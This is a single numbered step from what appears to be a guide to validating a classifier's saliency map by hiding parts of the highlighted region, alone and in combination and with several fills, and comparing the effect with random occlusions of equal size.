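4. Use: freeze the map and hide parts of the kept region, singly and in combination, with more than one fill. Compare the effect with that of hiding random parts of the same size. If hiding a part makes no difference in any combination, the classifier didn't need it for this prediction, however bright it is on the map.
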